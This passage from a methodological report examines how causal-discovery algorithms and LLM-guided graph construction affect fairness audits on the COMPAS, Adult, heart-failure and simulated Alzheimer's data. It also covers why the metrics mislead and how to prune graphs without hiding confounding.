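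But if race stands for a social position from birth, postcode is a mediator, and the part of the 25 points due to postcode is an effect of race. FCI could not test this, because the data contain no postcodes.

Rho and colleagues caution that another algorithm could give a somewhat different graph. Their method can combine estimates from several candidate graphs, but for COMPAS they used only one. The narrow interval around the spurious effect therefore does not reflect uncertainty about the graph.

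### Sex, race and income in the Adult data

Adult is a dataset of 48,842 people from US census records, with 14 attributes and a label for whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers often use it to study discrimination by sex or race. Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 of the records and seven variables: age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours and income. They did not include race, so their results on Adult concern only discrimination by sex.

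With GES, the total effect of sex was 19.6 percentage points against women if sex influences age, and 15.7 if age influences sex. Neither arrow makes sense as a causal claim, but the men and women in the data may differ in age for reasons unrelated to any effect of sex. It is therefore reasonable to treat age as a confounder, which favours the estimate of 15.7 points.

Here, the algorithms still disagree when age is treated as a confounder. GES finds a single indirect path, from sex through marital status to income, with an estimated effect of 11.9 points. PC and FCI also find an arrow from sex to education. Under one possible orientation of their remaining arrows, the estimated effect is −0.3 points through marital status alone and 13.2 points through the paths that involve education. Binkytė and colleagues class marital status as a proxy for sex and education as a legitimate explanation.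 Nearly 12 points of the disadvantage therefore look like indirect discrimination in the GES graph, while almost all of the indirect effect looks explained in the PC and FCI graphs oriented this way.

Other studies of Adult used different sets of variables. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, ran PC at the same 1% level on 11 attributes, including race, each reduced to two categories. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income. The direct effect was 2.5 points, and the effect through marital status was 17.5 points. They counted only effects above 5 points as discrimination, a threshold taken from 1975 British legislation, and so found indirect but not direct discrimination against women.

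*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) compared PC, GES and FCI on a larger set of variables that includes race. The table shows what each study found about the direct arrow from sex to income.

| Study | Algorithm | Race included? | Direct arrow from sex to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Wu | PC | Yes | Yes |
| Binkytė and colleagues | PC, FCI, GES | No | No |
| Binkytė and colleagues | SBCN | No | Yes |
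| Zanna and colleagues | PC, GES | Yes | Yes |
| Zanna and colleagues | FCI | Yes | Unresolved |

PC and GES each appear on both sides, so the choice of algorithm does not by itself determine the result. The longer lists of variables don't obviously explain the difference either, because adding mediators tends to remove direct arrows rather than create them. How the variables are coded and how many records are used probably matter. Zhang, Wu and Wu report 65,123 records, which is more than the full dataset contains, and PC's tests are more likely to keep weak edges when there are more records.

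The graph that Zanna and colleagues learned with GES has no directed path from race to salary. An auditor who used only this graph would report that race has no effect on salary. A strict complexity penalty alone can't explain the missing path, because with 48,842 cases and race in two categories, GES should keep any partial correlation above about 0.015. The algorithm may have found that other variables account for the association, or it may have drawn arrows into race, which would also leave race without a path to salary. An auditor can rule out the second possibility by forbidding arrows into race before the search.

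Of the attributes that Zanna and colleagues examined, only marital status had a fully directed path to salary in the graph that FCI learned. They classed race, sex and age as unresolved because each had a path to salary on which FCI had not directed every arrow. The graph may therefore still allow race to affect salary. A summary that lists only the confirmed paths would not distinguish unresolved paths from absent ones.

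Zanna and colleagues use their comparison of the three graphs to introduce Causal Cards, a form for recording how a fairness claim depends on the graph. They did not estimate effects from the graphs, and they say the comparison doesn't show that the three are equally plausible.

An undirected arrow can also change the practical advice given to developers. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the advice to keep all features when training a model, which is based on earlier findings that dropping features tends to increase bias. GES learned a graph of ten Adult variables with two undirected arrows, one of them between gender and occupation, so the data are compatible with up to four graphs. Monjezi and colleagues simulated data from two of these graphs, trained models with various features removed, and measured bias as the gap between men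 and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners.

In the graph where gender influences occupation, dropping features usually increased this gap, by as much as 15 percentage points. In the graph where occupation influences gender, dropping features always reduced it, by up to 13 points. The paper interprets the arrow from occupation to gender as occupation shaping how society perceives gender. An auditor who assumes that gender precedes occupation can reject that graph.

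### A graph with one path from three attributes

Zanna and Sano compared the effects implied by five learned graphs of Adult, with race, sex and age as the sensitive attributes and salary as the outcome. PC and GES produced one graph each. The language model GPT-4 produced the other three, one through pairwise questions, one through breadth-first questions, and one through Zanna and Sano's own method, which ranks the questions by priority.

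Their method had the best results on Child, a medical benchmark graph about heart disease in newborn babies, with 20 variables and 25 arrows. Its F1 score was 0.533, and the next best method, NOTEARS, scored 0.356. F1 combines precision (the share of learned arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows that the method found). However, they chose their method's settings by searching 1,000 trials for the highest F1 against the true Child graph. An auditor can't tune a method that way on Adult because its true graph is unknown.

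The results on Adult were very different from one another:

| Method | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Bias score | Indirect paths | Direct paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 0.3892 | 0.2436 | 0.1457 | 2.0878 | 401 | 3 |
| PC | 0.3861 | 0.1989 | 0.1872 | 2.0713 | 32 | 1 |
| GES | 0.2142 | 0.2066 | 0.0075 | 1.1490 | 5 | 2 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 0.0077 | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.0415 | 0 | 1 |
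| Breadth-first questions | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 11 | 0 |

The graph learned by the method that did best on Child also left out race. It had one direct path and no indirect paths, and its total effect was one fiftieth the size of PC's.

Zanna and Sano say such a small graph is easy to interpret and avoids the false routes they suspect in the graphs from PC and pairwise questioning. They call it "a compelling alternative" where an application needs a concise graph. But they warn that the low total effect may mean the graph leaves out variables that matter for fairness. If an audit needs a thorough account of indirect routes, they suggest PC or pairwise questioning instead.

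That warning matters more for an audit than the gain in readability. A reader can understand a one-path graph at a glance but will learn nothing from it about race. The figures in the table do not show whether the larger graphs are better, because the measures have several problems.

### Why the path counts and bias scores mislead

The number of paths is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Pairwise questioning found more than twelve times as many indirect paths as PC but a smaller indirect effect. Breadth-first questioning found 11 indirect paths with almost no effect, and GES found five with an effect of 0.0075.

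Path counts also grow quickly as a graph gains arrows. Suppose an attribute has an arrow to each of k mediators, and each mediator has arrows to the outcome and to every later mediator. Each non-empty selection of mediators, taken in order, forms one indirect path, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 of them. Three mediators give 7 paths and seven give 127. Three attributes with seven shared mediators would have 381 indirect paths, close to the 401 from pairwise questioning. Pairwise questioning tends to produce direct arrows for indirect causes, and each extra arrow can create many new paths without adding evidence of discrimination.

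The bias score is the total effect divided by the variance of the outcome, which is the same for all five graphs because they describe the same salaries. Dividing each total effect by its score gives about 0.186 in every row, which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when roughly a quarter of people earn more than $50,000. The score is therefore about 5.4 times the total effect and adds no information about the graph.

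A score of 2.07 also does not measure a share of the variation in salaries. For example, if an attribute with two groups of equal size changed the probability of a high salary by 20 percentage points, its score would be 0.2 / 0.186 = 1.08, but it would explain 0.2² × 0.25 / 0.186, or about 5%, of the variance.

Zanna and Sano take PC's high score as a sign that its graph contains spurious paths, but a real effect would also raise the score. A low score could mean either that the system is fair or that the algorithm has deleted the arrows that carry discrimination.

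The table also combines race, sex and age into one figure, so a reader can't tell how much of PC's 0.3861, if any, comes from race. Effects with opposite signs could cancel in the sum.

Combining the attributes also mixes units. In their table, Zanna and Sano do not identify the attribute on the single path in their own method's graph. If it is sex, an effect of 0.0077 means that men and women differ by less than one percentage point, which would be surprising given Binkytė and colleagues' estimates of 15.7 to 19.6 points for sex. If it is age in years, 0.0077 means 0.77 points per year, or 23 points between people aged 25 and 55, so an effect that looks negligible in the table could be large.

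An auditor would get more from these five graphs by reporting each attribute separately and checking its effects against the raw gap between groups.

### Heart failure: comparing learned graphs with an expert's

Clinical researchers can sometimes use a graph drawn by an expert as a reference. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues did this in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, with records of 299 people with heart failure. The 13 variables include gender (the sensitive attribute), death (the outcome), age, smoking, diabetes, several blood measurements and ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat).

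The expert's graph joins 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. The table compares it with the learned graphs, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

| Algorithm | Edges found | Edges also in the expert's graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI | 11 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

Every algorithm missed more than 60% of the expert's edges. Such low recall is unsurprising because, with so few patients, the weaker links in the expert's graph would usually fall below the algorithms' cut-offs. ICA-LiNGAM, which looks for linear effects with non-normal noise, had the highest recall even though the data mix continuous measurements with yes-or-no variables. Binkytė and colleagues excluded a related algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, from their COMPAS comparison because those data were also mixed.

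The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard for judging the algorithms. It rests on one expert's judgement and published research, and the expert drew it after the data had been collected. It also contains cycles, in which variables influence each other. These may be medically realistic, since a weak heart can damage the kidneys and kidney disease can strain the heart, but none of the four algorithms can represent them faithfully in an acyclic graph. Some of the expert's edges that the algorithms missed may be too weak to matter, or wrong.

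The study then estimated the effects of gender on death under the expert's graph and under the FCI graph. Figures are in percentage points.

| Effect of gender on death | Expert's graph | FCI graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88 | +3.17 |
| Indirect | −4.48 | +5.03 |

Both effects changed sign, but the standard deviations of both estimates under the expert's graph were above 39 points. The direct effect moved by about 10 points, roughly a quarter of one standard deviation, so the change of sign could easily be noise rather than a result of changing the graph. The study describes both direct effects as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

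Under the FCI graph, which left only one mediator, ejection fraction, the standard deviations were below 10 points. A simpler model usually gives more stable estimates whether or not it is correct, so the low standard deviations do not make these estimates more trustworthy. As with the COMPAS score, the reported uncertainty does not account for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

The graphs differ more clearly in the roles they give the variables. The other covariates contributed to the indirect effect of gender under the expert's graph, but under the FCI graph all of them except ejection fraction moved to the spurious effect, so the audit treated them as confounders. Smoking, for example, would no longer count as a route by which gender affects survival. The estimated contribution of ejection fraction also fell, from 3.59 to 2.41 points.

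Some of the reclassified variables had no edges in the FCI graph, so according to that graph they are neither mediators nor confounders. They were grouped with the confounders because the template requires every variable to be in a group, not because there was evidence that they influence both gender and death. Auditors who sort variables from a learned graph should list isolated variables separately and use medical or social knowledge to decide their roles.

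### How much weight to give a disagreement

When two graphs of the same variables disagree about whether an arrow exists, at least one of them is wrong. So if an effect is zero under one algorithm but not under another, the zero alone can't support a finding of no discrimination. The auditor first has to find out why the arrow is missing from one graph, starting with easily checked explanations such as an arrow pointing in an impossible direction, a strict cut-off or different coding.

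On Adult, PC and pairwise questioning gave almost the same total effect, 0.386 and 0.389, but divided it differently between direct and indirect effects. This disagreement does not show that the graph with more arrows is right, because both graphs may contain false arrows. Different mistakes can also produce similar totals.

Agreement between algorithms is also weaker evidence than it seems. PC and FCI joined the same pairs of variables in the heart-failure data and learned the same structure in Binkytė and colleagues' version of Adult, but both rely on the same kind of independence test, so an error in the tests would affect both. All the algorithms also work from the same columns. As Zanna and colleagues point out, Adult has no direct measures of discrimination by employers, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no algorithm can add a node for them.

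To check whether a sparse graph omits a real causal path from race to income, researchers need data whose true paths they already know. A partly simulated version of the Adult dataset allows this check because its causal graph is fixed in advance.

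## Tests against a known graph: do accurate graphs keep the route that matters?

When GES finds no path from race to income in real census data, nobody can tell whether it missed one or none exists. Researchers avoid this problem by simulating data from rules they write themselves. If those rules make income depend directly on race, a learned graph with no arrow from race to income is wrong.

An expert's graph of real data, like the one for heart failure in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, gives a weaker test because the expert may be wrong. Data simulated from an expert's graph will match it, although the graph may still be wrong about the disease.

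Two studies with simulated data let readers compare structural accuracy (how well the learned arrows match the known ones) with pathway recovery (whether the learned graph keeps the routes from the sensitive attribute to the outcome).

### A simulated version of Adult

For *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano wrote rules that generate the 15 variables of the Adult dataset from a graph with 28 arrows. Two of the arrows run directly from sex and race to income. The graph also has 25 indirect paths to income, 14 from sex, 8 from race and 3 from age. A hidden variable representing social privilege affects years of education, capital gains, working hours and income. Zanna and Sano added noise to the numerical variables and randomly changed 5% of the values of the categorical ones. They ran each method on four datasets generated this way and averaged the results.

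| Method | Arrows drawn | Precision | Recall | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Reported total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted graph | 28 | | | 2 | 25 | 4.89 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 2 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Breadth-first questions | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 3 | 44 | 3.45 |
| Pairwise questions | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 3 | 222 | 6.66 |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0 | 45 | 6.29 |
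| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zanna and Sano's method, which queries GPT-4 about the highest-priority pairs of variables first, had the best F1 score (0.585). It found about 13 of the 28 planted arrows and added about four false ones. It kept both direct arrows to income and correctly drew none from age. But it found only about three indirect paths, and its indirect effect was 0.25, compared with 4.27 in the planted graph. On real Adult data, Zanna and Sano had found just one path from the three sensitive attributes to salary. Other paths might not have existed in that data, but the paths missed in this test are known errors because the planted graph contains them.

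Pairwise questioning found about 23 of the planted arrows and 46 false ones, including a direct arrow from age to income. Zanna and Sano attribute the inflated bias scores of pairwise and breadth-first questioning to such false arrows. But in their appendix, the direct effect is 0.519 in all three language-model graphs, with or without the arrow from age. The excess in the pairwise graph comes from the indirect effects, which add up to 6.14.

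GES found about 16 of the planted arrows, more than Zanna and Sano's method did, but it missed both direct ones. Recall measures the share of true arrows a method finds, but an auditor also needs to know which ones it finds.

NOTEARS and DAGMA found no path from any sensitive attribute to income, though both drew arrows from some of these attributes to other variables. An auditor has to check whether a path leads from race to the outcome, because checking only whether race has any edges would miss this failure.

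Zanna and Sano's tuning also favours their own method. As on Child, they chose the settings with the highest F1 against the known graph, this time from 200 trials per dataset, so the method's precision of 0.792 is probably optimistic. They tried only five penalty values each for NOTEARS and DAGMA.

### Why a total effect of 4.89 is not a probability

Income in this benchmark is a yes-or-no variable, so changing one attribute can change the probability of a high income by at most 1, and the effects of three attributes can add up to at most 3. The planted graph's total effect of 4.89 therefore cannot be a difference in probability or a sum of three such differences.

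Zanna and Sano write only that they used structural equations or interventional estimators. Multiplying the regression coefficients along each path and then adding up the paths could produce such a figure. With variables measured in dollars, hours and arbitrary category codes, that sum can be 3 or more.

The published rules imply much smaller effects. Before the random changes to the data, being a woman lowers the probability of a high income by about 31 percentage points, and being non-white lowers it by about 28. These figures assume that the categories are coded in the order the appendix lists them.

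The reported totals are also a poor way to rank the methods. Breadth-first questioning and GES come closest to 4.89, although one adds a false direct arrow and the other misses both true ones. The GES total is also doubtful because its direct and indirect effects add up to only 2.89. Zanna and Sano themselves warn that false paths can make a poor method appear to have detected the bias.

### Why PC and GES could hardly see the direct arrows

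Small group sizes do not explain why PC and GES missed the direct arrows. Zanna and Sano generated samples of 15,000 and 50,000 simulated people, of whom a third are women and a quarter are non-white.

The rules are the more likely reason. To have a high income, a person must be a white man with capital gains above roughly $4,000, at least about 14 years of education and a working week of more than about 40 hours, though the hidden variable shifts these thresholds a little. Capital gains that high occur almost only in one occupation, and under the rules, only white men born in the United States can have that occupation. In any other occupation, about 1 person in 700 would qualify.

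To detect a direct effect of sex, an algorithm has to compare men and women who have the same capital gains, education and hours. Among people who meet the three thresholds, almost everyone recorded as a woman is a man whose recorded sex was changed at random. The same is true of race, and more rows of the same kind would not help. A language model can suggest the arrows from sex and race without looking at the data. However, Zanna and Sano based the planted graph partly on published fairness research, which the model may have seen in training.

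Seven of the 28 planted arrows also have no effect, because 12 variables have arrows into income but the published rule uses only five of them. Of the 25 indirect paths, 15 end in one of these seven arrows. An algorithm that found exactly the arrows that have an effect would have a recall of only 21 / 28 = 0.75. Pairwise questioning scored 0.813, so it must have received credit for arrows that have no effect in the data.

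This test is good evidence that a graph can have high precision and still omit most indirect paths. It is weaker evidence that language models are better than PC or GES at finding direct discrimination.

### One route from sex to a cognitive test score

Nagesh and colleagues followed a single route through a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. Abdulaal, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues developed the graph with five clinical experts in *Causal Modelling Agents* (2024). According to *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), the graph contains the arrows on which at least two of the five experts agreed, and the experts' individual graphs differed substantially. Nagesh and colleagues used 100 rows of data simulated from this graph with linear equations.

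In the graph, sex affects scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking, only through brain volume. The estimated effect is −0.572, with a 95% interval from −0.695 to −0.440. The data are simulated, so this is not a finding about real men and women.

The language model, GPT-4o mini, saw the names and descriptions of the variables but not the data. Nagesh and colleagues then estimated the effect of sex under each learned graph in three steps:

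1. Regress each variable on its causes in the graph.
2. Multiply the coefficients along each path from sex to the score, and add up the paths.
3. Repeat this on 1,000 random resamples of the rows to get a 95% interval.

The verdict was a negative effect if the interval lay entirely below zero, a positive effect if it lay entirely above zero, and no effect otherwise, including when the graph had no path.

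Each language-model method ran five times. Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to get the reference graph, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean F1 | Mean Hamming distance | Runs with the true path | Runs with no path | Runs with a false direct arrow | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoT-CD | 0.691 | 9.4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Breadth-first questions | 0.653 | 13.0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
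| Pairwise questions | 0.586 | 17.8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

GoT-CD, which drafts and merges whole graphs, had the best average accuracy on both measures, but its graphs never contained the true path. Twelve of the 15 runs gave the wrong verdict. Eleven found no effect, and one found an effect in the opposite direction. The three correct verdicts came from graphs that contained the true path.

Five runs are too few to rank the methods with confidence. The difference in F1 between GoT-CD and breadth-first questioning has an interval from −0.060 to 0.145, and the difference between keeping the relevant route in none of five runs and in two could easily be chance. But the test shows that the method with the highest average accuracy can lose that route in every run.

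This is because F1 gives every arrow the same weight. GoT-CD's first run produced 18 arrows, 14 of which matched the 19 in the reference graph, so F1 was 2 × 14 / (18 + 19) = 0.757. Adding the missing arrow from sex to brain volume would have restored the whole route, because GoT-CD found the arrow from brain volume to the score in every run, but it would have raised F1 only to 2 × 15 / (19 + 19) = 0.789.

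### Where GoT-CD lost the arrow

GoT-CD's editing step deleted every arrow from sex in three of the five runs. In the logs, only one of the 15 drafts (three per run) contained the arrow from sex to brain volume. The merging step kept that arrow, but the editing step deleted it.

Most of the failure came from the drafts. Four of the five lacked the arrow to brain volume, so those runs would have lost the true path even without the editing step. Editing removed the path from the fifth. It also removed the remaining signs that sex might matter.

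Dropping the step altogether could lower accuracy, since it raised mean F1 from 0.680 to 0.691 on the Alzheimer's graph and from 0.256 to 0.298 on Child, though these gains could be due to chance. Nagesh and colleagues suggest a narrower change, in which the program keeps arrows from protected attributes unless the model outputs a reason to delete them, but they have not tested it. In a separate trial that varied the number of drafts, a false direct arrow from sex to the score appeared with one draft and with five, but not with three, so more drafts did not reliably prevent this error.

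### The right verdict from the wrong paths

Three of the four algorithms that learned from the data (PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA) found no path from sex to the score. The fourth, GES, kept the true path and gave the correct verdict, with a total effect of −0.843.

That total combines the effects of nine routes GES found from sex to the score, but the reference graph has only one. The true route, through brain volume, is among the nine, but its estimated effect has the wrong sign. The absolute values of the nine effects add up to roughly 4.0, about seven times the true effect. Since the total is −0.843, the positive effects must add up to about +1.6 and the negative ones to about −2.4.

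An auditor who reported only that sex lowers the score would be right, but one who used the graph to explain the effect would misdescribe brain volume's role. A graph that gives the correct total effect therefore needs a separate check before anyone uses it to divide that effect among particular routes.

### Missing arrows and invented ones

In four of GoT-CD's five runs, sex had no edges. Nagesh and colleagues argue that such an omission is easier to guard against than a false arrow, because anyone who looks at the graph can see that sex is isolated. In the graphs from pairwise questioning, the false direct arrow looks the same as a correct one, and in one run it led to a confident verdict in the wrong direction.

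The argument holds if someone inspects the graph. A reader given only the estimated effects sees a zero, which looks like good news. An isolated attribute is also an unusually obvious omission. In the Adult test, GES drew 44 arrows and found dozens of indirect paths, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that both direct arrows were missing.

The data can reveal some of these errors. In the Alzheimer's graph, nothing causes sex, so the simple association between sex and the score estimates the total effect. An auditor who calculated it from the same 100 rows would see a clear negative association and know that a graph with no path from sex was wrong. This check would not catch the GES graph's errors, because that graph gives a total effect with the right sign but divides that effect among the paths very inaccurately.

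### Scoring a graph by the effects it gives

Some researchers have proposed measures that depend on what an analyst would do with the graph. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) argues that the number of differing edges, known as the Hamming distance, does not measure performance when the purpose is to estimate effects. It instead checks, for each pair of variables, whether the learned graph gives an adjustment that is valid in the true graph. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) had introduced a similar measure and found in simulations that reliable causal conclusions need more data than the Hamming distance suggests. *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (2024) reports that deleting or reversing edges also affects such measures much more than it affects the Hamming distance.

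These measures are closer to what an audit needs, but at least one version can miss an isolated attribute. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) describes a version that assumes the analyst adjusts for all the ancestors of the cause (its direct and indirect causes). If sex is isolated in the learned graph, it has no ancestors, so the analyst adjusts for nothing. That is also the correct adjustment in the true graph, where nothing causes sex. The measure therefore counts no error for the effect of sex on the score, even though the learned graph has no path between them.

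Comparing the groups directly would give the right total effect despite the missing arrows, but multiplying coefficients along the graph's paths, as Nagesh and colleagues did, would give zero. With either method, the graph cannot show how much of the effect passes through brain volume.

An average over all pairs can also hide an error on the pair that the audit is about. With 11 variables there are 110 ordered pairs, and only one of them runs from sex to the score. An auditor who tests a discovery method on simulated data should record separately whether the method recovers each route that the audit will report.

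### Tests with newer models

Both studies used old language models: Zanna and Sano used a January 2024 preview of GPT-4, and Nagesh and colleagues used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which a 2026 model can leave out a sensitive attribute and researchers check its graph for a known route to the outcome. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the closest tests do not establish whether they do.

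Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, gave six models the eight variables of Asia, a network about lung disease. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00 on a version of F1 that also penalises uncertain answers. Most models tended to draw too many arrows, and several of the weaker ones added a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness, skipping the diseases in between.

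The Asia network has no sensitive attribute, and models may have memorized it. When Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the network's name and variables, it reproduced the arrows perfectly. On the Alzheimer's graph, the same test gave an F1 of zero. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) tries to prevent recall by giving the variables neutral names before asking models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 about them. A test of fairness pathways could do the same, but hiding which variable is race would also prevent the model from using what it learned about race in training.

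*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) comes closer to an audit. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the variable names and protected attribute for 12 fairness diagrams, listing each diagram's variables in five different orders. The model had to decide which variables were confounders and put the rest in causal order. It matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts, while the best of four open-weight models matched it in 36. But the template draws an arrow from the protected attribute to every variable that isn't a confounder, so the model could not isolate the attribute.

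Most of the nine mismatches would not change an audit of the final outcome. In six, the model put the mediators in a different order, which does not change the overall direct and indirect effects in the Standard Fairness Model. The other three concerned a system that removes online posts, with the author's language as the protected attribute. The model classed the content of the message as a confounder, while the reference diagram has it as a mediator. If content is treated as a confounder, any gap in removals that arises because speakers of different languages post different content would count as spurious, not as an effect of language. Okanović and colleagues consider both versions defensible, depending on whether "content" means what the author intended to say or what they wrote.

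## Deciding how much of the graph to keep

There are good arguments for both sparse and fuller graphs. A learned graph can lose the causal paths that an audit is meant to examine. An auditor could keep every possible arrow to avoid this, but that causes other problems.

### The case for a sparse graph

Other people need to check a causal graph before anyone relies on it. A criminologist or a former defendant can point out which arrows seem wrong in a diagram with seven of them. Reviewing the 401 indirect paths that pairwise questioning found in the Adult data would be impractical, since it would take about 33 hours at five minutes per path.

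Adjusting for fewer variables can also make estimates much more stable. In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated data with 15 variables besides the attribute and the outcome. Twelve had no direct influence on the outcome. With 1,000 cases, the estimated direct effect averaged 0.35 when they adjusted only for the outcome's direct causes. When they adjusted for all 15 variables, it averaged −0.01 and its variance was more than 12 times as high. With unlimited data, both adjustments should give the same estimate.

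A graph with few arrows also has less room for false routes.

### The case for a fuller graph

A sparse graph is easier to read but assumes more, because each missing arrow is an assumption that neither variable directly affects the other. The graph that GES learned from the heart-failure data joins 7 of the 78 pairs of variables, so it makes 71 of these assumptions. The expert's graph has 27 edges and makes 51. A reviewer who checks only the arrows will miss most of what a sparse graph assumes.

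Missing arrows can also create false evidence of discrimination. Maasch and colleagues ran PC on COMPAS data for 6,150 Black and white defendants. At the 0.5% and 1% significance levels, PC found only two direct causes of reoffending, race and prior offences. Adjusting for prior offences alone gave a direct effect of race of almost 6 percentage points, which was highly significant. At the 5% level, PC also kept the arrows from age and sex, and the estimate fell to 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 3.4. Black defendants in these data are five years younger on average than white defendants, so the estimate from the sparser graphs probably included an effect of age.

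Fuller graphs have their own risks. The more variables a graph contains, the more likely an auditor is to adjust for a collider by mistake. For example, both race and the COMPAS score may affect whether a court detains a defendant, so an audit of the score should not adjust for detention. Extra variables can also make estimates unstable, as in the simulation with 15 variables, and each extra mediator can double the number of paths.

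### What can go depends on the question

The auditor should therefore decide what to keep by asking what each variable contributes to answering the audit's question, rather than by choosing a number of arrows. If nothing confounds race, a graph with the single arrow race → score is enough to estimate the total effect of race on the score. A graph with 27 arrows may still be useless for measuring the effect through prior offences if it lacks the arrow from race to prior offences.

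An auditor who needs only the total effect of race on the score can leave out a mediator. As in the earlier example with education, the arrow from race to the score then represents both the direct effect and the effect through the mediator, so calling it direct discrimination would be wrong.

**A confounder must stay unless other variables block its route.** In the example of the fired teachers, suppose that neighbourhood affects dismissal only through the school's budget (apart from its influence on the class):

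neighbourhood → class level → dismissal

neighbourhood → budget → dismissal

An auditor who adjusts for the budget can leave out neighbourhood, because the adjustment blocks the only confounding path. If neighbourhood also influenced dismissal in another way, the auditor would have to keep it.

**An auditor can always leave out a variable that is unrelated to both the attribute and the outcome.** The weekday on which a clerk opened the file is probably such a variable.

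Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the attribute does not bias the total effect, though keeping it usually makes the estimate more precise. If the variable also affects a mediator, as parental help affected education in the earlier example, leaving it out biases the direct and indirect effects.

### Removing a variable and marking what it leaves behind

Simply erasing a variable also erases the associations that it explains. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) recommends *latent projection* instead, which removes the variable but keeps a record of its influence. To remove a variable V, the auditor makes three changes before erasing it:

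1. If A → V and V → B, draw an arrow from A to B.
2. If V → B and V → C, draw a double-headed arrow between B and C.
3. If a double-headed arrow joins A and V, and V → B, draw a double-headed arrow between A and B.

A double-headed arrow between two variables means that they share a cause the graph does not show. The auditor can remove several variables in any order and get the same result (*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, 2014). The smaller graph implies the same independences among the remaining variables as the original (*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, 2026).

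Projection shows when something important is missing, but it cannot restore information the auditor has discarded. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) gives a test for whether the remaining data are enough to estimate the total effect of a single variable, here the attribute. They are enough if no path of double-headed arrows leads from the attribute to a variable that the attribute also has an ordinary arrow to.

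Here is how the test works in three cases:

- **Neighbourhood.** Removing it leaves a double-headed arrow between class level and budget. Class level has no ordinary arrow to budget, so the effect on dismissal is safe.
- **Age.** In the Standard Fairness Model, a double-headed arrow joins race and age. Removing age leaves a double-headed arrow between race and the score, alongside the ordinary arrow from race to the score. The graph fails the test, so age has to stay.
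- **Parental help.** Removing it leaves a double-headed arrow between education and the score. No double-headed arrow touches race, so the total effect is safe.

The test does not show how the total effect divides into direct and indirect effects. In the parental help example, the true direct effect was −3 and the indirect effect −2. If the noise is normally distributed, a model without parental help, in which both effects are −2.5, produces exactly the same data. Readers can see that this problem exists from the double-headed arrow between education and the score, but they could not if parental help were simply deleted from the graph.

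Projection also shows why leaving out race rarely simplifies a graph. In a COMPAS graph where race has arrows to three mediators and the score, and double-headed arrows to age and sex, removing race deletes these six edges but adds 14 double-headed arrows. *Variable elimination, graph reduction and efficient g-formula* (2022) gives a procedure that removes variables carrying no information about the effect in question and leaves an ordinary DAG with no double-headed arrows.

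### Grouping variables into blocks

The Standard Fairness Model simplifies the graph without isolating race, because the template always includes arrows from race to the mediators and the outcome. For a full COMPAS graph with seven variables, the auditor must make a decision about each of 21 pairs. With the template, the auditor only has to sort five variables into confounders and mediators and check for hidden common causes.

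The template's drawback is that it gives one indirect effect for all the mediators together. In hiring, for example, an effect through qualifications may be legally acceptable even when one through an applicant's address is not. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen résumés, therefore splits the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and proxies for demographic groups.

The size of each part can depend on which mediator changes first. Suppose giving applicants from one group the qualifications typical of another raises their chance of an interview by 10 points if their addresses stay the same, but by 6 points if their addresses have already changed. *PopResume* averages the effects from the two orders, which gives 8 points for qualifications.

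Averaging settles how the effect is defined but does not guarantee that it can be identified from the data. Binkyte and colleagues caution that the separate effects of race through social status and through education cannot be identified if one of these mediators affects the other. An auditor who needs the separate effects has to represent the mediators individually in the graph and defend further assumptions.

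Plečko and Bareinboim also examine what happens when the template's no-confounding assumption fails. The template allows race and the confounders to share a hidden cause, but no other pair of groups. If the mediators and the outcome share one, as they could through intensity of policing in an audit of reoffending, the total and spurious effects can still be estimated but the direct and indirect effects cannot. If any other disallowed pair shares one, none of the effects can be estimated from the template.

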